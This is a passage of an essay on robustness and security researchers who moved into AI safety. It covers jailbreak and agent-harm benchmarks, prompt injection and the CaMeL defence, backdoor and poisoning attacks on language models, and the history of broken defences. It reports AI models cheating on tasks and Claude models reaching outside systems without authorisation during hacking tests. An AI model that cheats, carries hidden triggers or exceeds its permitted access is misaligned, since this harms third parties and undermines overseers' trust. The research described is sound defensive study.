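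OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, but the range across all 20 models was much wider. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Small cheats matter if they predict worse behaviour elsewhere. Cawley (2026) makes this argument in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and it has some support. InternetUA describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But the tracker counts only the cheating, and a low score could also come from a model that recognises when it is being tested.

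Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and it publishes an independence policy. But it sells services to some of the companies it ranks, and Kolter, one of its founders, sits on the board of the company that came first. There is no sign that these ties affected the results, but they are a good reason for other organisations to repeat the test.

### Kolter at OpenAI

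Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors and its Safety and Security Committee in August 2024. The committee made recommendations on important safety decisions, and its members then included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman left the committee later that year, which made it more independent of management, and Kolter became its chair. The committee consists of directors and is separate from the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of employees.

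In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reports that by November 2025 the committee had four members and could stop the release of a model it considered unsafe. Kolter told O'Brien that it could, for example, ask for a delay until the company had taken particular precautions. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. This account therefore doesn't show how willing the committee is to use its power.

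The position became more important in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to let OpenAI adopt a new structure that made it easier to raise money and earn a profit. OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the board of the nonprofit foundation that formally controls the business, but not on the business's own board. California's agreement gave him the right to attend all of the business board's meetings and to see what it learned about safety decisions. The only other person named in the agreement was the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

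Kolter said the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy nonprofit Encode and one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, thought Kolter was a good choice. Calvin was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire its own staff, but said the commitments might have no effect in practice.

Kolter told O'Brien that an agent might leak data after reading malicious text, or that someone might steal a model's weights. He also said that a model might help people design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that chatbots might damage their users' mental health. He said the committee's work was not limited to "existential concerns", which implies that it includes them. But his examples in the published interview mainly concerned attackers, misuse and effects on users, and none was about a system that pursues aims of its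 own.

Someone who looked through Kolter's record when he joined the board in 2024 found no public statements on alignment or extreme risks, and no work focused on them. Kolter had also not signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. This is weak evidence about his private views, but it distinguishes him from Hendrycks and Steinhardt, who had written about catastrophe for years.

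OpenAI and Kolter describe his field differently. When it announced his appointment, OpenAI (2024) wrote that his work mostly concerned "AI safety, alignment, and the robustness of machine learning classifiers". In a statement printed in a Carnegie Mellon University article, *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, Kolter offered expertise on "AI safety and robustness", without mentioning alignment. His own page adds the security of language models but also leaves out alignment.

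His later research has a similar emphasis. In the abstract for his conference talk *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, Kolter (2025) wrote that developers needed to be able to strictly enforce their policies, and named "bad actors" as the threat. He planned to discuss methods including safety pre-training, which builds safer behaviour into a model from the start of training. This fits the 2023 paper's advice to stop relying on later repairs.

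Kolter came to AI safety by following robustness research to a new kind of model, and the speed of AI progress probably influenced him too. He had attended OpenAI's launch party in 2015, but he told O'Brien that very few people, even specialists, had anticipated the current growth in capabilities and risks. His subject and responsibilities have changed a great deal since his work on handwritten digits, but he remains interested in enforcing a rule against a determined opponent.

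### Andriushchenko's benchmarks

Maksym Andriushchenko also started with guarantees for image classifiers. In 2017 he and Matthias Hein published a guarantee for two-layer networks, which Wong and Kolter cited as closely related to theirs. During his doctorate he worked on Square Attack, which looks for adversarial examples by random search without gradients, and on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences.

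In slides from one of his talks, Andriushchenko divides his career into a doctorate on robustness and generalisation, two years on the safety of language models, and a current interest in the science of AI safety. The dates of his papers fit this account. He now leads an AI safety and alignment group in Tübingen, Germany.

His first large project on the new subject was *JailbreakBench* (2024), whose other creators included Eric Wong. Earlier jailbreak studies had used different requests and different definitions of success, so readers could not compare their results. JailbreakBench uses a fixed set of 100 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if another language model, used as a judge, classifies the answer as fulfilling the request. A matching set of harmless requests shows whether a defence works only by making the model refuse too much.

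The project accepts any kind of attack, including adaptive ones, and stores the successful prompts so that others can check them. In the first results, an attack that Andriushchenko had helped develop did best overall. It relied on random search, like Square Attack, and usually succeeded even against Meta's Llama 2, which resisted the other attacks almost completely. A judge model can make mistakes, so small differences between scores mean little.

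*AgentHarm* (2024), which Andriushchenko wrote with researchers from Gray Swan, the UK's AI Safety Institute and elsewhere, tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks that a chatbot could only help a person plan. A request to commit fraud might require the agent to search for information, write messages and send them. The tools are harmless imitations, and the researchers withheld 30% of the tasks from public use to keep them out of training data.

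AgentHarm scores an agent on how much of a harmful task it completes and separately records whether it refused. This corrects a flaw in many jailbreak tests, which can count an attack as successful even if it leaves the model too impaired to be useful. Several leading models carried out many of the malicious tasks without any jailbreak. Simple jailbreaks written for chatbots also worked on agents, which could still complete tasks with several steps. The study shows that training a model to refuse in conversation does not reliably stop it from carrying out harmful tasks as an agent, but its tools are imitations, so it doesn't measure how much harm an agent would do in the real world.

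In his slides, Andriushchenko asks whether anyone can derive robustness guarantees for AI safety. A guarantee for an image can specify exactly how much each pixel may change, but nobody knows what a meaningful guarantee would look like for a language model. He also writes that "AGI (whatever that means) is coming and we are underprepared". Because his subject, job and stated aims have all changed, he is one of the clearer cases of a researcher coming to AI safety through robustness. He does not explain in the slides what prompted the change. Chatbots gave him both a new target for his methods and a reason to worry, but it is unclear which affected him first.

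### Dawn Song and the security view

Dawn Song, a computer security professor at Berkeley, had worked on adversarial examples for years before the rise of chatbots. Her group altered physical objects so that classifiers misclassified them, and some of those objects are now in the Science Museum in London. She also co-wrote several of Hendrycks's early papers.

In a December 2023 talk, *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, Song (2023) introduced her argument as "coming from security background". She said that attackers always follow new technology and sometimes lead it, and that the rewards for attacking AI would grow as it controlled more systems. Anyone designing a safety mechanism should therefore assume that someone will try to defeat it.

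Song's main evidence was DecodingTrust, a set of tests covering eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Her team found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 under ordinary conditions but worse under some attacks. She thought this might be because GPT-4 was better at following instructions, including an attacker's. If so, making a model more capable could also make it easier to misuse.

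Song told the audience that attacks had made tremendous progress while defences had advanced extremely slowly, and that no effective general defence existed. She saw some promise in work on reading and changing a model's internal representations, which Hendrycks led and she took part in. Zou and Kolter also worked on that project, which led to circuit breakers six months later. Song had long asked what happens when someone tries to make a computer system fail, and she was now asking the same question about language models and their internal states.

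## Nicholas Carlini and others from computer security, from 2023

Like Dawn Song, Nicholas Carlini came from computer security. For years he thought that people who worried about language models were mistaken, and he changed his mind slowly. His late move to AI safety is the best documented of any security researcher's because he wrote about his change of mind in unusual detail.

### From voice commands to poisoned data

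Carlini earned his undergraduate degree and his doctorate at Berkeley, where David Wagner, a computer security professor, supervised him. The essay *fun toys* (2026) recounts one of his early attacks, which hid spoken commands in noise so that a voice assistant carried them out while its owner heard no words. In 2017 he and Wagner published an attack on image classifiers that became a standard test of new defences.

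Projected gradient descent limits the size of the change and searches for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. In its simplest form, their attack lowers the quantity

(size of the change)² + c × max(0, highest other score − score of the chosen label)

Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 9 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and the attacker wants "dog". The second term starts at 5c and reaches zero when the two scores are equal. After that, the only way to lower the total is to make the change to the picture smaller. The attack tries several values of c, because a low value may not change the label and a high one may produce a larger change than necessary. Because the attack uses the network's raw scores instead of the probabilities computed from them, it also beat a well-known defence that had hidden the gradient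 by making the probabilities extreme.

Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018 and began attacking other parts of machine learning systems. On his home page from those years, he described how he and two colleagues had copied a network's parameters almost exactly by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. In 2021 he and ten co-authors showed that GPT-2 would reproduce hundreds of pieces of its training data, including personal information.

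For another attack, Carlini bought expired web domains. Developers often share large image collections as lists of web addresses, so whoever owns a domain decides which pictures later users download from it. The purchases gave his team control over 0.01% of the pictures in several popular collections, which would be about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million in LAION-400M. The podcast Latent Space placed this research between jailbreaks and existential risks. The research dealt with weaknesses that someone could exploit immediately, and it did not depend on a view about how powerful AI would become.

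### Are aligned models "adversarially aligned"?

In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether a model trained to be helpful and harmless stays harmless when a user looks for the worst possible input. Florian Tramèr, a professor at ETH Zurich, was a co-author.

The researchers compared two related models, one trained only to chat and the other also trained to avoid harmful output, by trying to make each produce a particular toxic phrase. The better of two existing attacks succeeded 61% of the time on the first model and 8% on the second. The researchers then used brute force to build test cases that they knew had a successful input, and the existing attacks failed to find it. The 8% success rate was therefore weak evidence that alignment training had made the second model robust.

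Models that accept images as well as text were easy to attack. Gradient methods work much better on images because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word. Carlini and his co-authors conjectured that better attacks on text would work too. The automated jailbreaks he published with Andy Zou and others a month later largely confirmed this.

Carlini and colleagues measured harm crudely, only checking the output for words on a list. They wanted to know how badly a model could behave, not to imitate a practical attacker. They connected this to existential risk in one conditional argument: if the alignment researchers who fear for humanity's survival are right, a single successful attack on a very advanced model could be devastating. The argument doesn't commit Carlini and colleagues to sharing that fear.

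### How he changed his mind

Carlini first heard a serious case that advanced models might be dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI had just built GPT-2 and held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss its implications. Carlini (2025) recalled in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons. GPT-2 did no damage because it was too weak to hurt anyone, and the people at the dinner who worried about its successors had a point.

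He had also misjudged how useful the models would become. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) looked back at his talks from about 2018 to 2021 and found that he had dismissed language models as "fun toys". He had been fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word would never write coherently for more than a few paragraphs or form an internal picture of the world. He kept his low opinion after GPT-3 and even after PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that could explain jokes. He wrote that he had been wrong and had since changed his mind.

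Using the models seems to have persuaded Carlini more than any argument about risk did. By August 2024 he estimated that they made him at least 50% faster at writing code, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. That year Carlini also told alignment researchers in a talk that they had "a harder problem and maybe less time" than his field had had with adversarial examples.

Carlini was now mostly uncertain about how capable models would become. In March 2025 he wrote that he would not be surprised if they outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only became somewhat better and cheaper. He still expected some obstacle to stop the rapid growth in abilities, but said he had no idea what it would be. He noted that this made him a sceptic among San Francisco's alignment researchers and "the crazy one" among ordinary programmers.

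### Leaving Google DeepMind

On 5 March 2025 Carlini announced that he was moving to Anthropic. He said he was leaving Google DeepMind, which had absorbed Google Brain, because of a dispute about publication. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he argued that research on the security and flaws of machine learning should be open by default, and that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without publicity or legal hedging. He said that DeepMind's leaders disagreed, that getting papers approved had become much harder, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his papers through. He kept the details of his complaints private, and this account gives only his side.

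He had spent several months choosing between joining Anthropic and starting a nonprofit for security research, and had also briefly considered applying for a university post. He had several potential funders for the nonprofit and had worked out much of the logistics.

He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of leading models before anyone deployed them. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising other people on theirs, which a professor or the head of a nonprofit has to do. Finally, he could leave Anthropic after two months without harming anyone else, whereas a nonprofit or a university post would need a commitment of two or three years.

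Before accepting a job at Anthropic, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from founders to junior researchers. He concluded that they shared his safety concerns and would let him publish, although he acknowledged that he had received assurances other people might not get. He added that nobody should ever trust a company completely.

Carlini wrote that he did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, though he had "large error bars", and he did not present the move as a response to an approaching superintelligence. He committed to one year and said he should probably rethink his decision completely if such a system looked possible by the end of it. He described his future work as "safety and security" and did not separate the two. The nonprofit he had considered was for security, which suggests he would have continued much the same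 research without Anthropic.

### What he came to fear

Twelve days later, Carlini explained why he was now worried about AI when he had not been five years earlier. His argument in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* depends more on cost than on intelligence. A swindler may need hours of research to write a convincing email to one particular victim, so such attacks pay only against valuable targets. If an attempt succeeds once in 1,000 tries and brings in $10,000 when it does, it is worth making only if it costs less than $10. A person's time costs more than that, but using a model may cost less, and the model does not get tired or feel guilty about cheating the elderly.

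He applied the same reasoning to surveillance, which governments have had to limit because it takes people to watch and listen. He also feared mass unemployment, and gave at least a 10% chance that the US unemployment rate would exceed 10% within five years if governments did nothing. And he worried that rulers who no longer needed human officials would lose a check on their power, because officials, unlike an obedient model, can refuse an order or leak it.

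Carlini treated human extinction as the most extreme of the same range of risks. He thought it less likely than the other harms and expected it to come later, since it requires a more capable system. He concluded that the best way to reduce this risk was to persuade people of the nearer ones and build policies that could later be extended. He thought this could be wrong if AI improved from useful to superhuman within weeks, or if society watched the nearer harms arrive and did nothing.

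Another difficulty with his plan is that rules against AI-written fraud might not extend to the extreme scenario he describes. Those rules limit what people do with models, while the scenario involves a model acting without human oversight.

By the end of the year Carlini was playing down the problem that had made his name. For years he had opened talks with a picture of a cat that a classifier labelled "guacamole". In a keynote to language model researchers, which he later published as *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), he said that nobody had really needed to worry about that attack, but that he didn't regret spending eight years on the subject because it had taught the field a lot. He spent the rest of the talk on harms such as lost jobs, higher electricity prices near data centres and chatbots that had encouraged suicide. He also warned his audience that he worked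 for Anthropic and would benefit financially if language models succeeded.

Near the end, in a passage reproduced in hpc.social's *quoting nicholas carlini*, Carlini addressed researchers who find the extreme risks fanciful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justifies building the models by citing benefits as large as eliminating most cancer. Carlini suggested that anyone who dismisses risks on that scale should ask what benefits they really expect, and whether those would be worth the risks.

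### Mythos

Much of Carlini's work in 2026 has been testing what Anthropic's models can do. In February he described how Claude agents working in parallel had built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Chris Lattner, who has built several compilers, thought it was remarkable that the result was about as good as what a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project.

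The same ability to work with code makes a model useful for finding vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. In an essay inspired partly by a podcast interview with Carlini, the security expert Thomas Ptacek argued that AI agents are unusually well suited to this task because they already encode a great deal of existing code and the documented kinds of flaw, can test whether an attack works, and never get bored. Willison collected some independent support from people who receive vulnerability reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, said that AI-generated security reports had changed within about a month from obvious rubbish to real findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them.

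That February, Anthropic opened a new model called Mythos to internal review, and Carlini tried it on his laptop between events at a wedding in Bali. Its abilities staggered him, according to a press report quoted in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* reports that he told Bloomberg Mythos had soon got past security protocols and reached sensitive data. According to OODA Loop's summary, the company's experts also warned that Mythos could hack the systems beneath most modern computing. Carlini evidently helped raise the alarm, but it is unclear from these accounts how much his advice influenced the decision to withhold the model.

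In April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public. It gave selected companies access so that they could strengthen their defences, and said the model had found thousands of unfixed flaws in common software (Semafor, *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release*, 2026). Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei later said the company had held the model back for four months. A company gains some publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell, and Futurism noted that outsiders could not yet check Anthropic's claims. The Linux and curl maintainers' experience makes the claims more believable, though it concerned AI tools in general.

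Restricting access also dealt with a problem that Carlini had described a year earlier. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would receive only what the user types, which can't establish whether someone asking it to find a flaw wants to repair the program or break into it. Refusing every such request would make the model useless to defenders. Choosing the users avoids the problem but leaves everyone else without the tool.

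In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and a related model, Fable, on security grounds (Semafor, *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials*, 2026). The action was prompted by a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. Axios reported on 15 June that Carlini was to meet the Commerce Department that day with Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, and Dave Orr, its head of safeguards. According to the Axios article, as Willison quotes it, one possible solution was to make sure that nobody could jailbreak the models, though perfect resistance might be impossible. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare, but Carlini's part in that outcome is not public.

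Carlini was therefore still at Anthropic three months after his trial year ended. His page at MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, lists him as a research scientist at Anthropic.

### Tramèr, Rando and Papernot

Florian Tramèr has often worked with Carlini, including on the GPT-2 and domain-buying studies. He also came from security, and as a student he helped show that outsiders could copy commercial models by querying them. His group at ETH Zurich studies the security and privacy of AI, and much of its recent work concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that an agent then reads.

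AgentDojo, which the group released with colleagues in 2024, tests agents against these attacks on 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email or booking travel. It scores an agent on both finishing its task and ignoring the attacker.

Tramèr, Carlini and researchers at Google then helped design a defence called CaMeL (2025), which does not depend on the model recognising an attack. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot take any action, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the user's files, that instruction cannot become part of the plan. The design follows standard practice in computer security, where engineers assume that some component will fail and limit the damage it can do. CaMeL would not help if the planning model itself were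 misaligned.

Javier Rando did his doctoral research in Tramèr's group and moved to Anthropic in 2025. In 2023, he and Tramèr showed that someone who corrupts enough of the human ratings used in alignment training can plant a secret word that makes the finished model answer any harmful request. The model behaves normally until someone uses the word, so ordinary tests would miss the attack.

At Anthropic, Rando worked with Carlini, the UK's AI Security Institute and others on a related attack. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to poison the models at every size they tried. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The poisoned documents only trained the models to produce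 gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the experiment doesn't show that more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant.

Nicolas Papernot, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, invented the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017. He also worked with Ian Goodfellow on CleverHans, a software library for testing models against adversarial examples. Much of his later research was on privacy. In 2025 he became co-director, with the law professor Catherine Régis, of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which the research organisation CIFAR runs.

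Papernot's appointment clearly changed his responsibilities, but it is less clear that it changed his research subject. When governments began to set up AI safety institutes, they needed people who knew how to test models for failures, and researchers in security and privacy had that experience. The appointment shows that Canada's programme treats such expertise as relevant to safety, but it is weak evidence of what Papernot thinks about advanced AI. Rando's case is a little different, because he was studying how to corrupt alignment training before a company with a safety mission hired him.

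### Does AI security count as AI safety?

Governments differ on whether to call this work safety or security. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, while Canada kept "safety". If safety includes preventing misuse, much security work counts as safety work, such as stopping a criminal from using a model to attack a hospital, regardless of the engineer's views on superintelligence. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team takes this view. It studies cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and states its mission as speeding up coordination on AI safety.

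Another argument is that alignment in the older sense cannot succeed without security. Even if a system has good aims, one strange input might replace them, and someone who steals the model can retrain it to have different ones. Rando's work on ratings shows how an attacker could even corrupt the process that is supposed to give a model its aims in the first place.

Recent accidents have made the boundary harder to draw. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

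Nobody had attacked the models in those tests. The incidents were ordinary security breaches for the organisations whose systems the models entered, but for Anthropic they also raised the alignment question of whether a model had reason to notice that its targets were real and, if so, what it did. A security team could prevent a repeat by disconnecting the network properly, without answering that question.

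The main argument on the other side is that security research can succeed completely in stopping attackers and still leave a model's own aims unexamined. Jailbreak tests can also be a poor guide to those aims. For example, a model can avoid the words on the 2023 list of toxic words for many reasons.

Another objection is that security usually protects a developer's control over its model, which helps only if the developer deserves that control. Carlini himself fears rulers served by obedient machines, and such a ruler would benefit from a model that no outsider could subvert.

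There is also the practical objection that companies would pay for much of this work even if nobody feared advanced AI, because they have commercial reasons to protect their models and customers. If all of it counts as safety, a company can report a large safety effort while doing little about problems that customers don't complain about. This objection applies less to research that companies might prefer to keep quiet, such as Carlini's published attacks. His dispute with DeepMind was about that kind of work.

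The case for counting security research as safety research is therefore strong where the danger is misuse and weaker where it is a model's own behaviour. MATS describes Carlini as studying "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models", which covers misuse and security respectively. Neither covers what a model might do on its own, which is the subject the four incidents raised.

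## Which skills and attitudes carried over

Robustness researchers who moved into AI safety brought a strong distrust of new defences. For years, teams had reported that their defences for image classifiers worked, and others had soon broken them. They had also learned to design attacks, compare defences on shared tests and judge a system by its worst behaviour. How much these habits help depends partly on whether the danger comes from an attacker or from the model itself.

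### The record of broken defences

By 2017 Carlini and Wagner had evaded ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, 2026). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explained how so many defences could pass their designers' own tests. Seven of the nine defences it examined hid their gradients, and of those seven, six failed completely and one partly.

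One of the seven, thermometer encoding, came from a team that included Ian Goodfellow. It replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change to a pixel usually left its row the same, and a slightly larger one made the row jump, so an attacker had no gradient to follow. Goodfellow's team designed an attack for this encoding, trained a network against that attack and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran the same kind of network normally but treated each jump as a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

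The original results had contained a warning. Adversarial examples that the team made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, although an attacker who can see inside a network should do at least as well as one who can't. Athalye and colleagues listed other warning signs, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, or a network getting some pictures right even when the attacker can change them without limit.

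Defenders responded by testing their work much harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none of them tried adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr's team, which included Aleksander Mądry, re-tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using only known techniques.

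The problem persisted in 2024. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini (2024) played a recording in which he broke a defence from a top computer security conference. The defended network labelled 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When he ran its developers' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, which they should have recognised as a sign that the attack was faulty. He then changed one character in the code so that the attack moved each picture in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

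Carlini did not name the defence, but the details fit Sabre. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), he describes breaking Sabre four times as its developers revised it, each time with a tiny change to their code. One revision rounded pixel values with a faulty function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. The original Sabre paper also reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by half the full range of brightness, which is impossible because such an attacker can turn any picture solid grey. Carlini gave GPT-4 the paper and a standard checklist, and it identified this error, which the conference's reviewers had missed. He gives only his own side of the correspondence with Sabre's developers, but he prints his changes to their code.

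### Why defenders misjudged their own work

A defender has to show that no attack works, so one successful attack is enough to disprove that. When an attack fails, a table of results doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak.

Even careful teams made this mistake. One of the thirteen defences combined a classifier with a separate detector for each class. If the classifier answered "dog", the dog detector checked the picture and could reject it. An attacker therefore had to fool the classifier and one particular detector, but the team's own attack wasted part of its permitted change on detectors for other classes. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to hold, because the team seemed to have done everything right. Their attack aimed at one wrong class at a time instead, and accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

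Other teams tested their defences with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. One team's attack combined four goals in a single formula, which made it hard to find out why the attack was failing. Tramèr's group replaced that attack with a simple search along the line between an ordinary picture and an adversarial one, and the defence's accuracy dropped to 0%.

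Researchers who have spent months building a defence hope that attacks on it will fail, so they may stop searching for one that works too early. This is a more likely explanation for the record than dishonesty, since the teams behind twelve of the thirteen papers replied to Tramèr's group and confirmed its results.

Carlini described his habits in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution interview. He starts with the simplest possible measure of success because it lets him see what is going wrong. He also compares each new defence with the many he remembers breaking. In 2024 he broke a defence from a top security conference, apparently Sabre, in an hour or two.

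He also thinks about results from the attacker's side. If a network gets 70% of pictures right under attack, an attacker who tries four pictures has about a 76% chance that at least one will fool it, assuming the attempts are independent.

The interview includes some direct evidence that mainly knowledge of how tests go wrong carried over. Carlini had advised students who were attacking language models designed to resist retraining for harmful uses. He said the lessons from adversarial examples still applied, but many of the techniques were very different and took the students a lot of work to develop.

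### A standard attack and a public ranking

If authors can't reliably test their own defences, one remedy is to give everyone the same strong test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose, which runs four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent that automatically take smaller steps when progress stalls. A third also uses the network's gradients, and the fourth is Andriushchenko's Square Attack.

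One of the improvements deals with a common accident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 changes none of its answers, but it can make the network so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. An ordinary gradient attack then fails, and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein had one of their attacks lower this ratio instead:

(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

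If a picture shows a cat and the scores are 9 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "frog", the ratio is (9 − 4)/(9 − 2), or 5/7. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the ratio. The predicted label is wrong when the ratio is below zero.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models, the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

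The public ranking RobustBench came later that year. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) wrote that researchers lacked a systematic picture of the field's progress. The ranking scores each model with AutoAttack. According to its website, it also accepts results from adaptive attacks because designers may start building defences that resist AutoAttack in particular. Tramèr and colleagues had already completely broken two defences that AutoAttack broke only in part.

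Shared benchmarks carried over to safety work fairly well. JailbreakBench, for example, follows the same approach as RobustBench. But nobody has built an automatic attack for language models as dependable as the one RobustBench uses, so a good score on a jailbreak benchmark is weaker evidence of robustness than a good score on RobustBench.

### The plateau

Once researchers had a reliable ranking, they could see how slowly the best defences were improving. The main test uses CIFAR-10 with the same limit on changes to each image as Mądry's 2017 tests. His group's network reached 45.8% accuracy in those tests, under a weaker attack than AutoAttack. By 2023 the record was 71%, and in 2024 it rose to 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a study of 186 models from RobustBench, gives the best result as 75.28%. The newest of the 98 models on the main test dates from 2024.

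Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The most robust network labels 93.6% of them correctly and the best ordinary network 99.5%, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of the difference comes from the networks' designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 12 when measured against the best ordinary network.

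The team that set the 74% record tried to find out why progress had slowed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For training pictures of perfect quality, it is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

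N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, E, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

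In a small study by Bartoldson's team, volunteers' accuracy on the altered pictures also levelled off near 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Even a network that saw exactly as people do would therefore fall short of 100%, so the score somewhat exaggerates how far networks have left to go. Faulty pictures do not explain the remaining gap of about 15 percentage points.

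### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Carlini used this plateau as a warning in his 2024 talk. He introduced himself as a computer security person who was probably one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment. He offered the story of a field that had spent ten years on a similar problem and made little progress.

According to Carlini, alignment researchers need a model that behaves well in the worst case, which is what his own field, adversarial robustness, had wanted from image classifiers. He says developers can easily make a model look aligned. GPT-4, for example, refuses if someone asks it how to end all humans. But users can get around such refusals by rephrasing the request, or by saying that their mother used to read them the recipe for napalm at bedtime.

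Gradient attacks use the same calculation as training, so anyone who can train an image classifier can test it by attacking it with almost the same program. This surprised Carlini, because people who look for bugs in ordinary software have no such method and must find them one by one. Even with this easy way to test defences, and after more than 9,000 papers, researchers were still publishing ones that failed at once. In 2020 he had thought that a straight line through the record scores would reach about 90% by 2024, but the scores levelled off.

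Researchers who test language models lose most of that advantage. An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but Carlini knew of no function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even with such a function, researchers searching for an attack would also need to measure whether they were getting closer. They instead measure how likely the model is to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". If they can't make that opening likely, a different wording of the request may still succeed. The gradient is also a poor guide when the input is text.

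Carlini expected alignment researchers to repeat his field's history in a worse form. He thought they would publish defences without being able to state their claims precisely, and that nobody would be able to check whether the defences worked.

When Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, Carlini agreed that it might, because an image can have a million continuous values, while a prompt may have a thousand words, each from a fixed list of about 100,000. But he could find out within two days whether an image defence worked, and he thought nobody knew how to do that for a language model.

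His main advice was to avoid any problem that contains the whole adversarial example problem and adds more to it. He said that if you choose such a problem, "you're going to lose." The plans FAR.AI had warned about, which fail if anyone can fool a helper model, pose this kind of problem.

He told the audience that there were many ways to avoid this but did not describe any. One good example is CaMeL, a defence he helped design the next year.

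### Is the field making progress?

Carlini developed the argument further with three colleagues from computer security. In *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), they wrote that attacks and defences in machine learning (ML) are harder to define, solve and evaluate for large language models (LLMs) than for image classifiers. They first subtitled the paper "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate", then changed this to "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress" for a 2026 conference.

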